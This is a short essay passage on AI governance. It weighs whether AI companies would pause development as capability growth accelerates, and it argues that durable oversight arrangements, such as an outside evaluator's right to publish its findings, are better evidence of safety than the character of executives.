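A pause will also put a company further behind if progress speeds up. If capability doubles every year, a company that pauses for two months lets an equal rival get about 12% ahead. If it doubles every month, the same pause lets the rival become four times as capable. A company that would pause in the first case might refuse in the second. But the danger may also be much clearer by then, and people who would not give up a month's revenue over a test result might give up a great deal to stay alive. We can't tell from the record of 2026 which effect would be stronger, because nobody has yet had to choose between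 safety and what they believed was control of the future.

The people making the decisions may also change. Companies replace executives, worried staff resign, and a government that thinks superintelligence is close may take the decision away from the company. Arrangements that outlast a particular management are therefore better evidence than the good character of its members. METR's right to publish what it finds at Anthropic would still be useful if the company's leaders changed their minds about safety, at least until they withdrew METR's access.
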